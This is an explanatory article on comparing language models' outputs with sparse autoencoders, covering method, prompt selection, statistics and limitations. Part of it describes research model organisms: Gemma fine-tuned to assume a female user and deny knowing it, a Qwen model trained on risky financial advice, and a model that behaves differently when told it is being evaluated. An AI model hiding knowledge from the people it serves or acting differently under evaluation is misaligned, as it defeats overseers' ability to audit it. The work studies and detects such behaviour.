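# Comparing language models by their generated text with sparse autoencoders

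## What is compared, and what a sparse autoencoder adds

Large language models differ in how they answer the same prompt. Some differences are in ability, such as when one model solves an equation that another gets wrong. Others are in manner, such as how often a model hedges, how it lays out an answer, or whether it asks what the user meant. Researchers can find differences in manner from the text alone by using a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small neural network attached to a language model. They collect two or more models' answers to the same prompts, use the SAE to tag each answer with the concepts it contains, and count which concepts appear more often in one model's answers than in another's. There are tens of thousands of possible tags, and nobody has to choose them beforehand. This kind of open-ended search is called model diffing.

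The usual way to compare models is with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. A benchmark measures only what its designers chose to measure. If a new version of a model begins to end every reply with an offer of further help, a mathematics benchmark will not detect the change, and no other benchmark will until somebody suspects it and writes a test. Developers make some such changes on purpose, while others are side effects of training. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that laboratories keep releasing models and that, beyond fixed benchmarks, it is hard to tell how the models' character has changed.

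A benchmark can miss how a model handles an unclear question. Jiang and colleagues quote an example from their set of user prompts, a riddle answered by xAI's Grok-4. A carton holds six eggs and two more go in. Somebody takes one out and eats it, then removes a spoiled one and replaces it at once. How many eggs have left the basket? Grok-4 replied that the riddle never mentions a basket. It considered that "basket" might mean the carton, and that the user might have wanted to know how many eggs are left in it, then asked for more context in case neither guess was right. A benchmark would mark the reply right or wrong based on a number (two if the question is how many eggs came out, seven if it is how many remain), without counting the model's effort to sort out the question.

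A single answer is weak evidence of a model's habits, since any model might misread a badly worded question. Identifying a habit requires counting how often a behavior appears across many prompts and comparing that count with other models' counts. Jiang and colleagues gave 1,000 prompts to each of ten models and concluded from the resulting 10,000 or so answers that Grok-4 clarifies ambiguities more often than the other nine. Reading that many answers by hand is slow, and people tend to notice what they expect. Another language model can read them instead, but Jiang and colleagues object that this gets expensive at scale and that the results can change with the wording of the instructions.

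### From activations to latents

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Each layer of the model then updates this list, mixing in information from earlier tokens. The list for one token at one layer is called that token's activation vector, or its activations for short.

These numbers contain a lot of information about the text. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) recalls a decade of research in which simple linear operations on the activations were enough to recover a word's part of speech or the noun a pronoun refers to. But each position in the list, or neuron, tends to respond to many unrelated concepts, so examining the neurons one at a time reveals little.

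An SAE rewrites the activations as a longer list in which most entries are zero. Its first half, the encoder, takes the activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ of a token and computes

$$\mathbf{a} = \sigma(\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}})$$

and its other half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the original from the result:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{a} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

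Training adjusts the matrices $\mathbf{W}$ and the vectors $\mathbf{b}$, $\sigma$ is a simple function that in common designs sets negative values to zero, and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the reconstruction. Each entry of $\mathbf{a}$ is one latent. When the entry is above zero, the latent is on for that token, and the decoder adds the latent's fixed pattern, multiplied by the entry, to the reconstruction. The decoder rebuilds the activation vector as a sum of a few of the many available patterns. The SAE that Jiang and colleagues used has 65,536 latents. The company Goodfire trained it on layer 50 of Meta's model Llama 3.3 70B.

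Training has to balance accuracy against sparsity. Because $\mathbf{a}$ is longer than $\mathbf{x}$, a network free to use every entry could simply copy the input across, and its latents would mean nothing in particular. One standard remedy is to minimise

$$\lVert \hat{\mathbf{x}} - \mathbf{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{a} \rVert_1$$

where the first term measures the error of the reconstruction, the second adds up the sizes of the latents, and $\lambda$ sets the price of using them. Another design keeps only the $K$ largest entries for each token and sets the rest to zero.

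### Why latents are readable, and where their labels come from

Peng and colleagues explain the intuition behind sparsity by noting that a collection of texts may touch on a vast number of concepts, while any one sentence touches on only a few. A network that can use only a few latents per token therefore does best, over many texts, when each latent stands for something that recurs as a unit. These units need not make sense to people, but they often do. Early SAEs trained on images had latents for edges. Some of the first SAEs trained on a language model, a small one with a single layer, had latents that responded to Arabic text and others that responded to citations in scientific papers.

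Training an SAE doesn't give its latents labels, so these have to be added afterwards. There are too many latents for people to label, so a language model usually does it. In the method that Jiang and colleagues follow, the model receives ten texts that activate the latent, with the activating tokens marked, and ten that don't. It is told to name the most specific property that the activating texts share and the others lack, and that the latent may respond to a pattern that starts before the marked tokens. The non-activating texts keep the description from being too general. Without them, the model could choose "polite reply to a user", which would fit many latents of an SAE trained on chat. The model's answer is a short phrase such as "mentions of dogs", which becomes the latent's label. To check a label, one can ask a language model which texts in a sample contain the concept and measure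 how well its answers match the latent's activations.

Labels are wrong fairly often. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a latent that picked out Italian places almost perfectly but was labeled as being about the names of researchers and scientific authors. Another, labeled "mentions of living rooms", responded to the English phrase but not to its French translation. Other latents do work across languages, such as one for the Byzantine Empire that Peng and colleagues show responding to English, French and Spanish. SAEs also suffer from feature absorption, in which the latent for a general concept doesn't activate in cases that a more specific latent has taken over. Some labels are also missing. Jiang and colleagues found existing labels for only 61,521 of Goodfire's latents, and they suggest this may be because the company removed many harmful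 features. If so, the missing labels would be a serious problem for comparisons that focus on harmful content.

### One model to read the text of all the others

Most interpretability research uses an SAE trained on the activations of the model under study, because the aim is to learn what happens inside that model. Peng and colleagues give the example of researchers at Anthropic, who found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in the activations of one of the company's models and manipulated it to make a chatbot that mentioned the bridge in every response. Such work requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders do not have for most commercial models.

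Jiang and colleagues apply the SAE to text instead. They take a single language model that has an SAE, the reader model, and run other models' answers through it. The reader model only processes the text at this stage and generates none of its own. The SAE encodes the resulting activations, and the latents that activate become the tags. The text can come from any person or model. With Llama 3.3 70B as their reader, Jiang and colleagues could compare answers from Grok-4, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, needing only to be able to prompt those models. The SAE tags every model's text with the same set of latents, so the counts are comparable, and existing tags can be reused when another model is added.

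This arrangement limits what one can conclude. If a latent for hedging activates while Llama processes an answer by Grok-4, that is evidence about the answer, but it does not show that Grok-4 has a similar latent or why Grok-4 hedged. Finding that out requires methods that examine the internals of the compared models. The comparison will also tend to miss any habit for which the reader's SAE has no latent. Which latents an SAE has depends on its training text, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge. They used about a million chatbot conversations, which suit comparisons of chat answers better than comparisons of, say, legal drafting.

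### A new use after disappointing results

The idea followed disappointing results for SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues had tested them on probing, which means training a simple classifier to detect a given concept from a model's activations. They used 113 datasets and included difficult conditions such as scarce data or wrong labels. Adding classifiers built on SAE latents to standard methods, such as logistic regression, gave no gain on average, and it slightly worsened performance when data was plentiful and balanced. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, had a similar failure when they used SAEs to detect harmful intent in user prompts, and announced that they would give fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

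Peng and colleagues argue that such results concern only one way of using SAEs. In probing, the concept is known from the start, so one can gather examples of it and train a classifier on the full activations, which contain more information than the SAE's version of them. Someone who does not yet know which concept matters has no examples to gather, but an SAE can supply a list of candidates. Errors also do less damage when SAEs are used this way. A latent that misses half the texts containing its concept is a bad detector, but it can still be a good hint, because once the concept has a name, one can check the texts for it directly without the SAE.

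The argument seems right within its limits, but the evidence for it is weaker than the reasoning. One of the two main successes that Peng and colleagues cite is a study that used an SAE to find which concepts in a text predict an outcome, such as how much engagement a news headline gets. It produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model or fitting a topic model did. The same five people wrote that study and the position paper. Kantamneni and colleagues had tried discovery as well as detection. A latent that responded to punctuation led them to a flaw in a dataset of human and machine writing, in which the machine's texts more often ended in a full stop. But ordinary logistic regression also pointed to punctuation. They do grant the SAE one theoretical advantage, because its latents separate many features while a single classifier isolates one coarse feature.

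Opinion at DeepMind was also unsettled. In an exchange that Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, copied under the team's post, one team member wrote that most of the appealing applications of SAEs are in hypothesis generation and discovery. Another commenter thought it unclear whether SAEs do this better than techniques that need only a model's output or that require no large upfront investment. Attaching a ready-made SAE to a separate reader model makes it possible to work from output alone and avoids most of the upfront investment. It does not settle whether the SAE finds anything that a language model reading the same answers would miss.

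Two signatories of the DeepMind post, Lewis Smith and Neel Nanda, went on to supervise the project that applied SAEs to the text of other models. Its first account, *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders* (2025), appeared on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, on 15 August. It presented the comparison of texts as one of four uses of SAEs in data analysis, and its summary already included the finding that Grok 4 takes more care than other leading models to state its assumptions. The paper by Jiang and colleagues followed in December 2025, and ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences, published it in 2026. Their procedure for comparing models runs as follows:

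1. Put the same prompts to every model and collect the responses.
2. Pass each response through the reader model and record which latents switch on.
3. For each latent, take the share of one model's responses in which it switches on and subtract the share for the other model. This is the frequency difference. With more than two models, name one the target model and subtract the highest share found among the rest.
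4. Keep the latents with the largest differences, at most 200, and have a language model label them afresh.
5. Have a language model condense the labels into no more than ten hypotheses, each a testable sentence of the form "model A does X more than model B".
6. Ask a language model acting as judge whether each response has the property in question, and recompute the frequency difference from its verdicts.

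## Choosing the models, the prompts and the responses

The investigator first has to decide which models to compare and which prompts to give them. Both choices limit the result, because the SAE can only reveal habits that appear in the collected responses.

### Which models to compare

The simplest design compares two models to find what one does more often than the other. This is useful to someone considering replacing one with the other. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared two releases of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the stable version and a preview from September 2025. Releases can differ in many ways at once, so comparing them can show that behavior changed but not why.

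The cause of a difference is easier to identify when one model is a fine-tuned version of the other, made by training the original on more examples. Any difference beyond chance then comes from the extra training, though it may be an unintended side effect. Jiang and colleagues compared LLaVA-Next, a model that also accepts images, with Vicuna-7B, the language model its developers started from. Kempf and colleagues used model organisms, which researchers fine-tune to have a known behavior so they can test whether a method finds it.

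An investigator can also compare one model's responses under different system prompts, which are instructions the model receives before the user's message. Jiang and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the line "[You are being evaluated]" or the line "[You are being deployed in production]", and compared its responses with those it gave without a system prompt. This design isolates a cause most cleanly, because only the added line and chance can explain a difference.

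Comparing one target model with many others shows what sets the target apart. Jiang and colleagues did this for Grok-4, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, comparing each with nine other models. The frequency difference subtracts the highest share among the other models from the target's share, so one other model with the same trait is enough to hide it. Suppose the target apologizes in 60% of its responses, one other model in 55% and the rest in 5%. The difference is only 5 points, even though the target apologizes far more often than most of the models. GPT-5 was among the nine models compared with GPT-OSS-120B, so a trait common to both OpenAI models would have been hidden.

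Researchers usually compare successive models from one developer to find a trend. Jiang and colleagues compared five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-5, and kept only the latents whose frequency rose with every release. This filter excludes habits that became more common and then declined, as well as those that became less common throughout.

### What has to be the same for every model

Every model gets the same prompts because latents respond to what a text is about as well as how it is written. *WildVis* (2024), a paper about a tool for browsing chat logs, describes a cluster of requests for Midjourney image prompts in one large collection of chatbot conversations and a cluster of chemistry questions in another. If one model answered the first collection and a second model the other, latents for image styles and chemicals would top the list of differences, and we would learn little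 about the models. Comparing real logs from two chatbots would have the same problem, since their users may ask for different things. Shared prompts also let an LLM judge compare two replies to the same question.

The system prompt should be the same too, unless it is under study. Adding the single line about evaluation raised the share of Gemini 2.5 Flash's responses that explicitly stated the aim of a coding problem by 23 percentage points. If only one of the models has a default system prompt from its vendor, that prompt could have an effect of similar size. Investigators should also record the exact model version and the sampling settings, most importantly the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is.

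Length limits can themselves create differences between models. Kempf and colleagues stopped each response at 1,024 tokens. Jiang and colleagues analyzed only texts shorter than 2,048 tokens, the maximum accepted by the service they used to run their SAE. Cutting off a long response removes its end, where a model might offer further help, and this happens more often to wordy models than to brief ones. Leaving out long texts avoids this problem but biases the sample toward questions with short answers. For models that reason before they answer, it also matters whether the reasoning counts toward the limit.

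One of the largest differences that Jiang and colleagues reported was in text encoding. Garbled special characters appeared in GPT-OSS-120B's responses 35 percentage points more often than in the next model's. The model, the service that delivered the responses, or the software that saved them may have produced these characters. An investigator who keeps the raw output can find out which.

### The prompts used so far

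Most of the comparisons to date rest on prompts that real users typed into chatbots:

| Study | Models compared | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Grok-4, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each against nine others | 1,000 chat prompts from an arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers |
| Jiang and colleagues | LLaVA-Next against Vicuna-7B | 1,000 chat prompts from the same arena collection |
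| Jiang and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash with and without a system prompt | 2,000 coding prompts from the APPS benchmark |
| Jiang and colleagues | Five generations of OpenAI models | 1,000 general chat prompts, then 185 role-play prompts |
| Kempf and colleagues | Two releases of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite; two model organisms, each against its original | 1,000 prompts from WildChat, with 500 more held out for testing |

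In *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered people free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to collect their conversations. They found that the resulting dataset had more diverse prompts and covered more languages than the other chat collections they examined. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) counts 1,039,785 conversations in WildChat, held between April 2023 and May 2024, 478,498 of them in English. More than half of a random sample would therefore be in other languages, which could weaken an SAE comparison because some latents work in only one language. The users were writing to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the prompts reflect what people asked of chatbots at that time.

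### A hidden assumption that ordinary prompts did not bring out

One of the model organisms in Kempf and colleagues' study shows how much depends on the prompts. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, had fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 9B to assume that its user is a woman. They trained it on 500 first-person questions for which the user's gender matters. For example, the model learned to answer a question about daily iron intake with the recommendation for women. They also trained it to deny knowing the user's gender, and they mixed in ten times as much unrelated chat. To check that the model had learned the assumption, they asked 400 two-choice questions whose right answer depends on the user's gender. The fine-tuned model did far better than the original, and about as well as the original did when told the gender.

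Kempf and colleagues compared this model with the original Gemma on their 1,000 WildChat prompts. They used the SAE-based method and an LLM-based one, in which a language model lists the differences between each pair of responses and a program then groups the lists into hypotheses. Neither method detected the assumption. Both detected that the fine-tuned model gave shorter, less detailed responses and sometimes repeated itself. These differences were real side effects of the fine-tuning.

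The failure had three possible explanations. The model might not have had the behavior, the behavior might have been very rare in the responses, or the methods might have missed it there. Kempf and colleagues ruled out the first by asking questions such as "What should I wear to a wedding?", which brought out the assumption. To decide between the other two, they had a language model rate each of the 1,000 prompts for how likely it was to reveal an assumption about the user's gender. Only 57 prompts scored 4 or 5 out of 5. For each of these, they drew 200 new responses from each model and had an LLM judge identify those that assumed a female user. The rate was below 7% for both models. It was slightly higher for the original model, but the difference was not statistically significant.

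They then rated 19,855 WildChat prompts and kept the 513 that scored 5. Again they found no significant difference. The judge was imprecise, since it gave opposite verdicts on two responses with nearly the same wording. Its errors could have obscured a small difference but seem unlikely to have hidden a large one. The fine-tuned model's shorter responses may also have left less room for remarks about gender.

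The result is therefore little evidence on whether an SAE can detect an assumption about gender, because the responses contained almost no sign of one. It does show a limit of every method that works from responses, which Cywiński and colleagues had measured directly. They gave a small language model everyday prompts, such as one about posture at a desk, together with the fine-tuned model's responses, and asked it to guess the user's gender. It was right 51.8% of the time, close to chance. Its accuracy rose to 85.4% when it also received the labels of latents active inside the fine-tuned model, which a separate reader model cannot supply.

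Even so, Cywiński and colleagues could extract the secret without access to the internals. They asked the fine-tuned model about it directly, wrote the first words of its reply themselves, and let it continue. The small model then guessed correctly about 95% of the time. In all these tests, its task was to identify the user's gender from two options, which is much easier than an open search.

A prompt on a related topic is not enough if the model can easily respond without assuming anything about the reader. One of the highly rated WildChat prompts, for example, asks for a guidebook article on staying safe in Morocco, which needs no such assumption. The fine-tuned model addressed the reader as a woman in 30% of its responses. The answer to the question about what to wear to a wedding, however, depends on who is asking.

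### How many responses a rare habit needs

If a model shows a habit in a share $p$ of its responses, the probability of seeing it at least once in $n$ independent responses is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

For this to reach 95%, $n$ has to be about $3/p$, so a habit that appears in 1% of responses needs about 300 of them. But a single occurrence doesn't show that one model has the habit more than another. For two models with rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, a standard approximation gives the number of responses needed from each:

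$$n \approx 7.85\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The factor 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none.

Suppose a habit can appear on only 57 of every 1,000 prompts, as in the Gemma case, and on those prompts one model shows it in 30% of its responses and the other in 10%. Over all prompts, the rates are 1.71% and 0.57%, and the formula gives about 1,360 responses from each model. With only the suitable prompts, about 60 from each are enough (author's arithmetic).

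Adding more broad prompts would not always be enough to detect this habit. Jiang and colleagues ignored latents with a frequency difference below 3 points, and the difference here stays at 1.14 points however many prompts one adds. A larger sample helps only if the investigator also lowers the threshold, which is safer with more prompts.

For a fixed number of responses, it is usually better to use many prompts once each than a few prompts many times. With $m$ prompts and $k$ responses to each, the variance of the estimated rate is

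$$\frac{B}{m}+\frac{W}{mk}$$

where $B$ is the variance of the habit's rate from prompt to prompt and $W$ is the average variance among responses to the same prompt. If the total $mk$ is fixed, only the first term can change, and it is smallest when $k=1$. Kempf and colleagues accordingly collected one response per model and prompt for the main comparison. Repeated sampling is useful for a different purpose, which is to learn how a model behaves on one particular prompt. A single response to the Morocco prompt would have missed the assumption seven times out of ten.

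### Why some prompts are held back

The formula above applies to a test of one habit chosen beforehand. An SAE comparison picks the largest of many thousands of differences, some of which will be large by chance. Checking a hypothesis on the same responses will find the same chance differences again. Forming hypotheses on one set of prompts and testing them on another avoids this problem. *VibeCheck* (2024), which presents an earlier method based on language models, did this, as did Kempf and colleagues with their extra 500 prompts.

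Jiang and colleagues checked their hypotheses on the same responses that had suggested them, and they counted a hypothesis as valid if the judge-verified difference exceeded 1 percentage point. This is a concern for the weakest entries, though not for Grok-4's habits of clarifying and offering more help, where the differences are between 19 and 46 points. One of the weakest is a difference of 1.2 points in sarcastic agreement between Gemini 2.5 Pro and the nearest other model, which amounts to 12 responses when each model has 1,000.

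A fairly small held-out set can give strong evidence when only one of the models shows the behavior. Kempf and colleagues' other model organism, a version of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B trained on risky financial advice, gave harmful advice on WildChat prompts too. Their hypothesis about this applied to only 17 of the 500 held-out pairs (3.4%), but the judge attributed the harmful advice to the fine-tuned model in all 17.

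### Broad and targeted prompts

Broad prompts are better for a first look at a new model, when nobody knows what to expect. They also give rates that can apply outside the experiment, at least if the prompts resemble what users ask. The Qwen case shows that broad prompts can reveal even a rare behavior, if ordinary requests sometimes trigger it.

Targeted prompts make sense when researchers have a particular suspicion to test, or when the model will be used in a field that general chat barely covers. Kempf and colleagues suggest that prompts chosen to elicit assumptions about gender might have exposed Gemma's, though they did not run that comparison. However, the measured rates hold only for prompts of that kind, and the search is less open because whoever picks the prompts has already decided where to look.

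A study can use broad prompts first and targeted prompts second. In their study of OpenAI's models, Jiang and colleagues used broad prompts to find pairs of latents, one in the prompt and one in the response, that became more strongly associated from one model generation to the next. One pair linked role-play to descriptions that bring lifeless objects to life. They then had GPT-4o write 185 role-play prompts and gave these to all five models, which provided far more relevant cases than a general sample would have. A model outside the comparison would have been a safer choice to write the prompts, since GPT-4o was one of the five.

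## Counting concepts in the responses

Once the responses are collected, ranking the latents takes only simple arithmetic, but each step discards some information and so affects which habits can rank highest.

### From one response to a set of tags

The reader's SAE gives every latent $i$ a value $a_{t,i}$ for each token $t$ of a response, with zero meaning off. A response of 300 tokens therefore produces 300 lists of 65,536 numbers, nearly all of them zero. Jiang and colleagues reduce these to a single list by keeping the highest value that each latent reaches anywhere in the response, a step called max-pooling:

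$$v_i=\max_t a_{t,i}$$

They then binarize the list, which means that they replace each value with a 1 if the latent was on and a 0 if it was not:

$$z_i=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } v_i>0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here is how three latents might respond to the sentence "Which basket do you mean?" (all numbers invented):

| Latent | Which | basket | do | you | mean | ? | Maximum | Tag |
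|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking what the user meant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 1 |
| Containers | 0 | 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 1 |
| Apologies | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### From tags to a ranked list

A latent's frequency for model A is the share of A's $n$ responses that carry its tag:

$$f_i^A=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} z_{i,j}^A$$

For two models, the frequency difference is

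$$\Delta_i=f_i^A-f_i^B$$

and for a target model $T$ compared with several others it is

$$\Delta_i=f_i^T-\max_{m\neq T} f_i^m$$

Suppose three models each answer 1,000 prompts, with these results (again invented):

| Latent | A | B | C | A minus B | A minus the higher of B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praising the question | 30% | 10% | 28% | +20 | +2 |
| Asking what the user meant | 24% | 9% | 7% | +15 | +15 |
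| Containers | 5.2% | 5.0% | 5.5% | +0.2 | −0.3 |
| Tables | 11% | 15% | 9% | −4 | −4 |

Praise ranks first when A is compared with B alone. When C is added, praise drops almost to zero and the clarifying question ranks first. A score of −4 for tables means that B uses them more than A in the two-model comparison, but in the last column it means only that some other model does. Here, C uses tables less than A does. Finding what a target model does less than all the others requires subtracting the lowest of their frequencies instead.

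Ranking by subtraction can give very different patterns the same score. Kempf and colleagues note that a finished hypothesis that applies to 10% of response pairs and always identifies the right model scores the same as one that applies to every pair and is right 55% of the time. Similarly, a latent found in 10% of one model's responses and none of the other's ranks the same as one found in 55% and 45%. A reader who found the first latent in a response could infer much more about which model wrote it.

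The two studies used nearly the same settings:

| Setting | Jiang and colleagues | Kempf and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reader and SAE | Llama 3.3 70B, layer 50, Goodfire's SAE with 65,536 latents | The same |
| Text given to the reader | Response | Prompt and response |
| Tokens counted | Response | Response |
| When a latent counts as present | More than one activated token (main text) or at least one (appendix) | Highest value above zero |
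| Latents kept | Difference above 0.03, at most 200 | Largest differences in either direction |

The threshold of 0.03 applies to the frequency difference and sets no minimum for how strongly a latent must activate.

### Trends and pairs

For a series of versions numbered 1 to $K$, Jiang and colleagues keep a latent only if

$$f_i^1<f_i^2<\dots<f_i^K$$

and rank the survivors by $f_i^K-f_i^1$. In their study of five OpenAI models, they took the top 50 latents on this list.

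Some habits appear only with certain prompts, and an overall frequency can hide them. For these, Jiang and colleagues used the pairs of prompt and response latents mentioned earlier, which they score by how much more often the two occur together than chance predicts. Let $P(i)$ be the share of prompts with latent $i$, $P(j)$ the share of responses with latent $j$, and $P(i,j)$ the share of prompt–response pairs with both. Pointwise mutual information is the logarithm of the ratio between the observed overlap and the overlap expected by chance. Dividing it by $-\log P(i,j)$ gives the normalized version, NPMI:

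$$\text{NPMI}(i,j)=\frac{\log\dfrac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}}{-\log P(i,j)}$$

NPMI is 1 if the two latents always occur together, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if they never meet.

In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 prompts ask for role-play, and two versions of a model each give 60 responses with poetic descriptions. In the old version, 6 of those 60 responses answer role-play prompts, and in the new one 40 do. The frequency difference is zero, because both versions write poetically in 6% of responses. But the overlap expected by chance is only 3 responses in each version, so the NPMI rises from 0.14 to 0.80. Using the same prompts for both versions also helps here, because any model will mention dogs when the prompt is about dogs, so the NPMI of that pair is high in every version and doesn't rise much.

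NPMI is unreliable for rare latents. If two latents each occur once in 1,000 pairs and do so in the same pair, their NPMI is 1, the maximum. Jiang and colleagues therefore required both latents to appear in more than 1% of texts. They also required an NPMI above 0.5 that rose from version to version. They considered a simpler measure, the larger of the two conditional probabilities $P(i\mid j)$ and $P(j\mid i)$, but it doesn't correct for how common each latent is, so a latent present in 95% of responses would look strongly tied to almost any prompt.

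With 65,536 latents on each side, there are about 4.3 billion possible pairs, of which roughly 70 passed the filters. Jiang and colleagues say they chose one of these for further study largely out of interest. A follow-up on that pair can confirm or refute it, but provides little evidence about how many of the others are real.

### One token or several

The paper by Jiang and colleagues gives two rules for when a response contains a latent. The main text requires more than one activated token, while the appendix requires at least one. Only the appendix's rule counts a latent that activates on a single token, such as the "Certainly" that opens a reply. Anyone repeating the study has to choose between the rules, and the choice matters most when the models write responses of different lengths.

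In Kempf and colleagues' comparison of Qwen with its version trained on risky financial advice, responses averaged 496 tokens for the original and 68 for the fine-tuned model. If a latent switched on by mistake at one token in 1,000, independently of everything else, the looser rule would tag 39% of the long responses and 7% of the short ones, a difference of about 32 points due only to length. The stricter rule would tag 9% and 0.2%, a difference of nearly 9 points (author's arithmetic). Real mistakes cluster on particular words, so the actual effect may be smaller, but it goes in the same direction for many latents at once.

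The SAE-based method can miss the length difference itself. It did not report one for Qwen, although the original model's responses were about seven times as long. Max-pooling discards the number of tokens, and the SAE may have no latent that represents brevity. Counting tokens separately before interpreting the list solves this problem. Tagging only the first 60 tokens of each response also removes most of the effect of length, but it misses patterns that appear at the end.

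Replacing the maximum with a sum or a mean wouldn't change the binary tags if any value above zero counts as "on". No latent has a negative value, so its sum and mean are above zero exactly when its maximum is. The choice matters only if the investigator keeps the values or sets a higher threshold. The maximum then measures how strongly a property appears at its peak, while the mean would dilute one offer of help at the end of a long reply, and the sum would grow with repetition. A binary tag ignores repetition, so a response that hedges once counts the same as one that hedges in every sentence. Jiang and colleagues list the way they aggregate latents among the choices that could be improved.

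The main reason to prefer the maximum is that it captures properties that appear only briefly in a response. Jiang and colleagues examined how much of this information is kept by a dense embedding, a list of numbers that summarizes a whole text but whose entries have no readable meaning. Using 10,000 chatbot responses, they trained classifiers to predict each latent's tag from the embedding. Some latents, including those for web addresses and command-line arguments, were much harder to predict than others of similar frequency. The labels of the least predictable latents described them about as well as those of the most predictable, which suggests that the hard ones were not simply noise. A web address may take up only a few tokens of a long answer, so a summary of the whole answer could plausibly lose it. However, Jiang and colleagues say that it is difficult to tell which kinds of latents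 are predictable.

### With or without the prompt

Jiang and colleagues gave the reader only the responses. Kempf and colleagues object that the meaning of a reply such as "Yes, you should do it" depends on whether the question was "Should I help my friend?" or "Should I hurt my friend?" Without the question, the reader cannot distinguish the two cases, so the method could miss a model that encourages harm in short replies.

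They therefore gave the reader the prompt followed by the response, but took each latent's maximum activation over the response tokens only. Both models receive the same prompt, so if the prompt tokens counted, any latent they activated would be on for both models, which would hide a real difference in the responses. The meaning of the question can still influence the tags, because the activations for each response token also reflect the text before it.

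Including the prompt can keep latents for the question's topic active throughout both responses, which makes them useless for telling the models apart. The prompt also used up part of the 2,048 tokens that Goodfire's SAE service accepted, although Llama itself can process much longer texts. Goodfire has since withdrawn the service, according to a February 2026 note on its *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*. The SAE is public, so researchers with enough hardware can run it themselves and set their own limit.

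Including the prompt seems well justified when responses are short or elliptical. It matters less for long answers, which usually restate enough of the question to be understood on their own.

### Concepts that are missing, divided or absorbed

An SAE can only tag concepts that it learned in training. Goodfire trained on chat conversations because SAEs trained on other text worked less well for chat. The company attributes this to some important latents that activate on the special tokens marking the turns of a conversation, such as latents indicating that the reply should have a certain style. Mixing in web text produced more varied latents, but also more that rarely or never activated. A broader training set therefore may not add the missing concepts, at least if the amount of data stays the same.

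Other concepts are spread over several latents. Goodfire often found "echo" latents that respond to similar inputs, and traced them to the penalty used in training. The penalty is the same for two latents at half strength as for one at full strength, so it doesn't discourage duplicates. In the larger SAE used for the comparisons, 537 latents carry the same label, "Offensive request from the user". Duplicates that switch on together can fill the list of 200 with one finding. A finding can also be missed if its duplicates switch on in different cases. For example, a habit that is 6 points more common in one model, split evenly among three latents that never overlap, shows up as three differences of 2 points, all below the threshold.

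Feature absorption can even make two models appear to differ when they don't. Suppose both ask clarifying questions equally often, but one asks mostly about software versions. If a latent for software questions has absorbed those cases, the general latent for clarifying questions will activate less often on that model's responses. The list would then wrongly show that the other model asks for clarification more. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that absorption is a weakness of their method and can make a latent miss many instances of its concept.

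A short formula shows when such errors are harmless. Let $p$ be the true share of responses with a concept, $s$ the probability that the latent switches on when the concept is present, and $u$ the probability that it switches on when the concept is absent. The measured frequency is $sp+u(1-p)$. If $s$ and $u$ are the same for both models, the measured difference is

$$\Delta=(s-u)(p_A-p_B)$$

A latent that detects half the cases and has a 5% false alarm rate would shrink a true difference of 10 points to 4.5 without changing its direction (author's arithmetic). A true difference of 6 points would shrink to 2.7 and fall below the threshold. The problem is more serious when $s$ or $u$ differs between the models, as with absorption or unequal length. The formula then no longer holds, and a difference can appear even when the true rates are equal.

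Deliberate removal of latents is a further concern for studies of a model's values. Jiang and colleagues suggested that it might explain why 4,015 latents, or about 6%, have no labels. They rely on a September 2024 statement by Goodfire about a different SAE, trained on layer 19 of the smaller Llama 3 8B. Goodfire says that it filtered out "a significant portion of harmful features" before releasing that SAE and offers safety researchers access to them on request. It is therefore a guess that Goodfire filtered the SAE for Llama 3.3 70B in the same way.

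Even if the removal happened, the SAE can still detect harmful content. It has many latents for offensive requests, and Kempf and colleagues' SAE-based run picked up the harmful advice of the fine-tuned Qwen model. But the removal could have taken out the finer distinctions that a study of values needs, such as the difference between describing cruelty and approving of it. If the list shows no such differences, that is only weak evidence that the models share the same values. An investigator who has the SAE's weights could also count the unlabeled latents and label those with large differences, since the procedure already writes new labels for the top latents.

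### How much the reader matters

Jiang and colleagues judged a reader using two kinds of comparison with known answers. They compared film descriptions of each genre with 500 descriptions from outside it, and ordinary chatbot responses with responses written in a prescribed tone. GPT-5 rated how well the top five latents matched the known difference, giving 1 for a match, 0.5 for a related concept and 0 otherwise. The average score was 0.75 for films and 0.80 for tones.

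The scores may be slightly too strict. For the tone "organized", a leading latent was labeled as marking transitions between questions and answers in educational content, which earned half a point. But the instruction for that tone was to structure each response as a list of frequently asked questions, so the label described the responses more exactly than the official answer did.

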